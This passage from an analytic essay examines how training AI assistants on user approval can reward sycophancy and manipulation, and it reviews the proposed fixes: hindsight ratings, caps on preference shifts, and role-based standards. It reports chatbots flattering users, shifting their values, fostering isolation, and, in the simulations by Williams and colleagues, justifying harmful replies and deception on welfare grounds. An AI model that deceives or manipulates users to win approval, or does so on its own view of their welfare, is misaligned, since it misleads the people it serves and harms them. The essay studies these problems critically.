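| Rating straight after the conversation, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants almost the same rating at first, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer who compared only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better assistant.

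Hindsight works well here because a screen either has the resolution or doesn't. It helps less when people learn the outcome but not what would have happened otherwise. The programmers in METR's first trial knew they had finished their tasks but wrongly believed AI had saved them time. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also can't protect Bob, because he will look back on his conversion with approval.

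A developer could go further and aim for what a user would want if she were better informed. That would help Ana if she had refused the drafting feature only because she wrongly believed it sent letters by itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. People's values sometimes change through drift or deliberate choice rather than learning, and the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. The AI could also misjudge what an informed user would want.

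### Limiting how much an AI changes people

Another approach is to penalize or cap the changes that an AI causes in people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose comparing a person's expected preferences with the AI to those she would have under some baseline, such as little or no intervention:

shift at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline

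An AI would have to keep each of these shifts below a maximum and their sum within a budget. Suppose that Ana's concern for wording would have stayed at 8 out of 10 without the AI, but falls to 7 in the first month of use and stays there. This counts as a shift of 1 every month, so the AI exceeds a budget of 6 in the seventh month, even though her preferences haven't changed since the first. Over a long enough period, any lasting influence breaks the limit, including that of a tutor who gives a pupil a love of chemistry. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for education might be a human tutor, which would allow such cases. But the limit would then depend on someone's view of how a good tutor should influence a child.

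The cap is one of five constraints in their proposal. Under the others, an AI must not

- set a person's short-term wants too much against her deeper values
- lead her somewhere that she would reject on looking back
- make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate
- close off her options while it is unsure what she wants

The constraint on factual beliefs looks the most practical. A developer could ask users factual questions before and after several months of use, without deciding how they ought to live. An AI that converted Bob would fail this test. It might pass the test of looking back, which uses the preferences he has at the end and so has the same weakness as final reward. The last constraint would protect users like Marek, whose friendships declined while he relied on a chatbot.

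Kanwal and Tran have not built an AI that follows these rules. They leave open how to measure preferences and how much change to permit, and they say that their constraints reflect choices about values. Their main criticism of ParetoUD is that it would often recommend doing nothing, but a tight enough cap on influence would have much the same effect.

### Standards for the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the target and instead have an AI meet the standards of its role, as people expect of a doctor or a teacher. They say a good general assistant doesn't overstate its certainty about what a user wants or which of two hard choices is better for her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm other people.

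Ratings would still be useful as evidence of whether the AI meets the standard. For instance, a developer could ask raters whether a reply corrected the user's mistake instead of which reply they liked better. Many developers already ask annotators about helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is misleading to call the answers personal preferences.

This deals with the GPT-4o problem more directly than a cap on influence would, because an adviser that misleads people with flattery is failing in its role, however much they enjoy it. But raters who can't tell whether a reply is true will still reward one that merely sounds true. People also disagree about what a role requires. If a companion chatbot urged Marek to phone his friends, some people would consider it a good companion and others would find it intrusive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people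 affected to negotiate the standards, and they warn against just counting votes, because a majority may overlook harm to a minority.

### What developers report doing

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI announced changes that directly address what went wrong. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when users seemed to like the new model.

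OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of and advice they come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. After a year, Marek had less to compare the chatbot with, and he would report high satisfaction.

Meta has described its methods in more detail. Nie and colleagues state that they aimed to increase engagement, and they judged each new version by how many people used the characters over seven days and how much they used them. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, by up to 19.4% among people who used the characters. The company found signals from users too noisy, so it relied mainly on trained annotators to judge which replies were more engaging. To help select training examples, it also used predictions of whether a user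 would carry on talking or give a thumbs up.

The company also screened for safety, tested general knowledge and checked whether replies were preachy or needlessly refused requests. It published no measure of whether users were better off. A week is also too short to detect the changes that appeared over three or four weeks in experiments with sycophantic and friendly chatbots.

### Whether discounting approval is paternalistic

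If developers stop trusting user approval, critics can fairly worry that they will rely on their own values instead. Han and colleagues make a version of this argument in favor of training on users' heart reactions. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers write, and their judgments may not match what ordinary users want. A researcher who admires bluntness might train a chatbot to criticize everyone's writing, including that of someone learning English who needs encouragement to continue.

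The worry is reasonable, but training on approval is not neutral either, because a developer has to decide which reactions to count, when to collect them and how much weight to give them. Carroll and colleagues' comparison shows that each way of doing this favours some version of the user over others. Users also don't get an equal say, because when one reply in a thousand gets a heart, the few people who give hearts shape the chatbot for everyone.

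The simulations by Williams and colleagues give a better reason to fear paternalism. When they had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and often justified deceiving the user on the same grounds. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, an AI that acts on its own idea of users' welfare could manipulate them as readily as one that pursues their ratings.

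Developers can discount approval without giving an AI that much licence. They can let users decide tone, length and subject matter, but not reward a reply for pleasing someone if it states a falsehood or conceals a failure. The chatbot could then still encourage the widow, as long as it didn't tell her that a wrong sentence was right. OpenAI has said that it wants to give users a choice of personalities and is exploring democratic ways of setting ChatGPT's default behaviour. A choice of personalities makes it less likely that one company's taste will govern how everyone's assistant talks.

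Developers can also ask users in advance how they want to be treated. Suppose a user says she wants to hear when she is wrong, and later gives a thumbs down to a reply that tells her so. A developer that keeps the candid behaviour is following her instruction rather than imposing its own values. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. She should be able to cancel the instruction, since otherwise the assistant would be holding her to preferences she may have good reason to give up. But an angry rating given when she wanted unhealthy food doesn't cancel it, and a developer shouldn't train the assistant as if it did.
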